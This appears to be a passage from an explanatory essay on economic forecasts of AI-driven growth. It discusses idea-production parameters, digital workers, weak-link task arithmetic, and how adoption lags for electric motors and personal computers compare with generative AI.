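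The model also can't represent AI that improves itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey argues that AI may also change the process of research, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The effect on growth could be large. Jones and Tonetti set φ, the parameter for how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, at −2, so ideas get harder to find quite quickly. Raising φ to −1, with everything else unchanged, would increase Φ in their slow version from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually. The explosion might not happen soon, since even the computer-industry version, with a Φ of about 2, takes roughly 40 years.

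Coey's suggestion of adding "digital workers" challenges the model less than it seems to, because in the equations a digital worker is another machine that can replace a person on a task. Digital workers speed up growth only if they can do tasks that other machines can't, or if firms can add them faster than other machines. Both conditions again depend on what AI will be able to do. Coey admits that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

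Cunningham objects that the low forecasts imply an implausibly small gain from human-level AI. An economist who expects human-level AI within 20 years but predicts only an extra half a percentage point of growth a year is predicting that machines able to do nearly everything people can will raise output by only about 10% over that time. In the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, output rises by 10% when just 5% of tasks become free. Even with σ at 0.3 and displaced workers who can't move to other work, only 21% of tasks need to become free for the same gain.

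An economist can still defend the half point by expecting human-level AI to arrive near the end of the 20 years, or by expecting firms to take decades to use it. Weak links alone don't justify the half point unless AI leaves most tasks unaffected, so the case for slow growth depends largely on adoption.

### How long adoption takes

Electric motors took three or four decades to speed up US productivity growth, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Personal computers took about 15 years, from reaching the mass market in 1981 to the pickup in productivity growth in the mid-1990s. According to survival8 (2026), a blog that sets out Jones's argument, offices needed spreadsheets, word processors and databases before computers were of much use.

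Arnon found that workers took up generative AI somewhat faster than the personal computer. On the podcast transcribed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated AI revenue at $175 billion a year, based on June 2026, and said it was growing about three times as fast as revenue from earlier technologies such as mobile and cloud computing.

A company can pay for AI long before it reorganizes around it. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* cites survey results in which most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and only about a third had begun to use it on a larger scale. The fast start may therefore shorten the whole process by less than the revenue figures suggest.

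More capable AI could also shorten the reorganization. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records. The more an agent can work as a new employee would, with the same files and instructions, the less a firm has to change before using it. Moll and Imas warn against taking this comparison too far, and argue that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. But if better AI spreads even somewhat faster, forecasters can't treat adoption as a limit that is independent of AI's capability.

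Whether a lag justifies a low forecast also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If generative AI takes as long to raise productivity as the personal computer did, its main effect will begin around 2037. That is one year after the Congressional Budget Office's current ten-year baseline ends, but almost two decades before the end of its thirty-year projection.
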